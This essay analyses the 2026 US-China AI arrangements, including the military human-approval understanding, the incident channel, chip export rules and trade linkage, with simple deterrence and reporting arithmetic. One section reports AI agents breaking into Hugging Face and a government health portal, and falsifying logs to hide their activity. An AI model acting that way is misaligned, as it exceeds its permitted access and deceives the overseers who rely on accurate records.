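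A more limited agreement, such as one requiring human approval before AI launches major military operations, may not need much enforcement. Suppose a state could gain a military advantage worth 3 units a year by removing human approval, but this would create a 1 percent yearly risk of an accidental war that would do it 500 units of harm. It would lose 5 units a year on average to gain 3, so it would keep human approval even if no one could check whether it did. If its leaders put the risk at 0.2 percent, they would expect to lose only 1 unit a year and would be tempted to remove it.

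Talking about risk could therefore do more than promises alone if it changed leaders' beliefs. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how they see the dangers and what each can do about them at home. VOA also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who says China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He supports clear limits because commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also says researchers have few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, so the two governments may have little evidence to persuade each other.

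Small agreements limit the damage if the other side cheats, because a state does not have to slow its own research to exchange information about accidents or keep a telephone line open. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest result could be a foundation for later cooperation. But a good record in such talks would be weak evidence that either state would honor a limit on training that slowed its research.

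### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two countries' 2026 arrangements are close to what R Street recommended. They came out of summits that also dealt with tariffs, minerals and drugs.

| Date | Trade and technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May, Beijing | Two boards to handle trade and investment | Governments to hold a formal dialogue |
| 23–25 September, Washington | Truce extended to 10 January 2027, plans for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way | Dialogue established, channel for AI incidents agreed |
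| 9 November | China extends its suspension of new rare-earth controls to 10 January | |
| 16–19 November | New American chip controls announced and brought into force | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen on 19 November |
| 24–25 November | China extends its suspension of a minerals ban to 27 January, and Washington plans a 20 percent tariff | |

After the May summit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). An article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with making the two countries' dialogue on AI more pragmatic, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

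Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results from the September summit. The two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House list is similar, according to The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026), but calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither list includes a limit on training, research or deployment. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

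The United States and China were still developing their incident channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They also planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models.

#### The understanding on military decisions

The most substantial promise came out of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. According to Xinhua's account of the meeting, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's version but much less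 specific.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer promise. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. Bessent's version covers far more, but nobody has said which operations count as major or how much a human has to do. A general who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds might comply with one government's reading and violate the other's. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

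### Whether a breach would cost trade

Both governments' September lists include the tariff cuts and the AI dialogue as separate items, and neither list makes one depend on the other. No official on either side appears to have said publicly that breaking a promise about AI would have consequences for trade. Discussing two subjects at one summit may help governments agree on both, but it does not create a threat to punish violations of one agreement through the other.

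Bessent described the military understanding as separate from the wider rivalry with China. Frudd reports that when CNBC asked how the United States could cooperate with China on military AI and also win the technology race, Bessent called these "very different" matters. He said that the United States had to stay ahead, and that requiring a human in major operations had nothing to do with competition. Keeping the two separate could protect the understanding from disputes over chips, but it also means that he made no attempt to use chips or trade to enforce it.

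The United States and China have linked trade to other conduct before. The United States had put tariffs on Chinese goods over the trade in fentanyl, an opioid, and halved them in November 2025 as part of a wider deal. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists China's side of that deal, which included stopping shipments of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, removing controls on rare earths and ending retaliation against American chip companies. The tariffs gave China a specific reason to act on fentanyl, but the AI talks include no similar incentive.

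#### Chips and minerals

The clearest threats across issues concern the chips that AI needs. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres anywhere that provide such a company with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to such a data centre, and they must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU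 Remote Access* (2026).

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. The dispute was about access to technology, and neither ministry accused the United States of breaking a promise about AI safety or military use.

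China can punish the United States by banning mineral exports, as it has before. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. Observers widely saw this as retaliation for American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China suspended the ban in November 2025 and extended the suspension by two months eight days after the new chip rule was announced.

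The short extension lets China punish the United States soon without making a new threat. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told VOA that China had kept its general licensing rules and its ban on exports for American military use, and that the suspension would end at about the same time as the tariff truce. But the day after China extended the suspension, Washington announced a plan for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, citing excess manufacturing capacity. If China let the minerals ban return in January, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was responding to the chip rule, the tariff or the failure of trade talks, so the ban would be a poor warning against any one of them.

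The truce is also a weak stake because it is short. If the two countries extend it two months at a time, and each extension has an 80 percent chance of success, the truce has only a 26 percent chance of lasting a year. In the running example, losing trade worth 4 a year meant future losses worth 16 at δ = 0.8. This risk of collapse would reduce those losses to about 1, so a threat to end the truce would deter very little. If each extension had a 95 percent chance, the losses would be about 5.7. As of late November, Xi was due to meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could agree on a longer truce.

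Access to American chips could be a more relevant stake, because a state that cheated on an AI agreement would probably want them. But China expects the United States to restrict them whatever China does about AI safety. According to TechRadar, Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips its companies can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. The less China depends on American chips, the less it would lose if a breach ended their sale. The United States could still offer to relax its chip controls if China accepted monitoring, but it would have to believe it could restore them quickly after a breach.

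The chip rule may improve detection more than deterrence. A group of 760 H100s would need over ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule's limit is low enough to cover any training run of that size by a Chinese company abroad. The required records could help American officials notice such a run, but would provide no information about training inside China.

Some proposals would use trade restrictions to enforce AI rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests an organization that would certify whether each state enforces common safety standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states and would stop selling AI chips to those states. Like Nordhaus's climate club, this would mostly punish states for refusing to join or enforce public rules. It would punish a secret government project only if the certifiers learned of it.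 The United States and China would also have to accept an organization that could cut off their trade, and neither has shown any sign of wanting one.

### Incidents that no government ordered

An incident channel does little to enforce limits on AI, but it could prevent mistaken punishment. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can do harm that their developer's government neither ordered nor knows about. According to VOA, Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. If an agent from a Chinese company shut down an American hospital in the same way, the shutdown could look like an attack by the Chinese state.

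Suppose 80 of every 100 such incidents are accidents and 20 are deliberate attacks, and that governments report 60 percent of the accidents through the channel, while attackers report 5 percent of attacks as accidents. After a report, the chance that an incident was deliberate falls from 20 to 2 percent. Without a report, it rises to 37 percent. A government that punished only unreported incidents would still punish 19 of the 20 attacks, but it would wrongly punish 32 accidents, compared with 80 if it punished every incident.

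The channel therefore reduces false alarms and also makes a failure to report informative. But if attackers learned to report as often as everyone else, the victim would learn nothing from a report. The two governments could make lying harder by expecting each report to arrive before the victim notices the incident and to include technical records and proof that the agent has been shut down. An attacker would then have to stop its own attack to make its excuse believable.

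Governments can report only the incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two countries would then need to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a report would likely be triggered by an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. He also said that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A detailed report could reveal what a new model can do, so governments may stay silent about accidents as well as attacks. If they reported only 10 percent of accidents, the absence of a report would do very little to show whether an incident was an accident or an attack.

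If both governments have promised that a human will approve every major military operation, neither can blame a machine for a large attack by its own forces without admitting that it broke the promise. Either could still blame a machine for a smaller operation, or blame agents that escaped from a private company.
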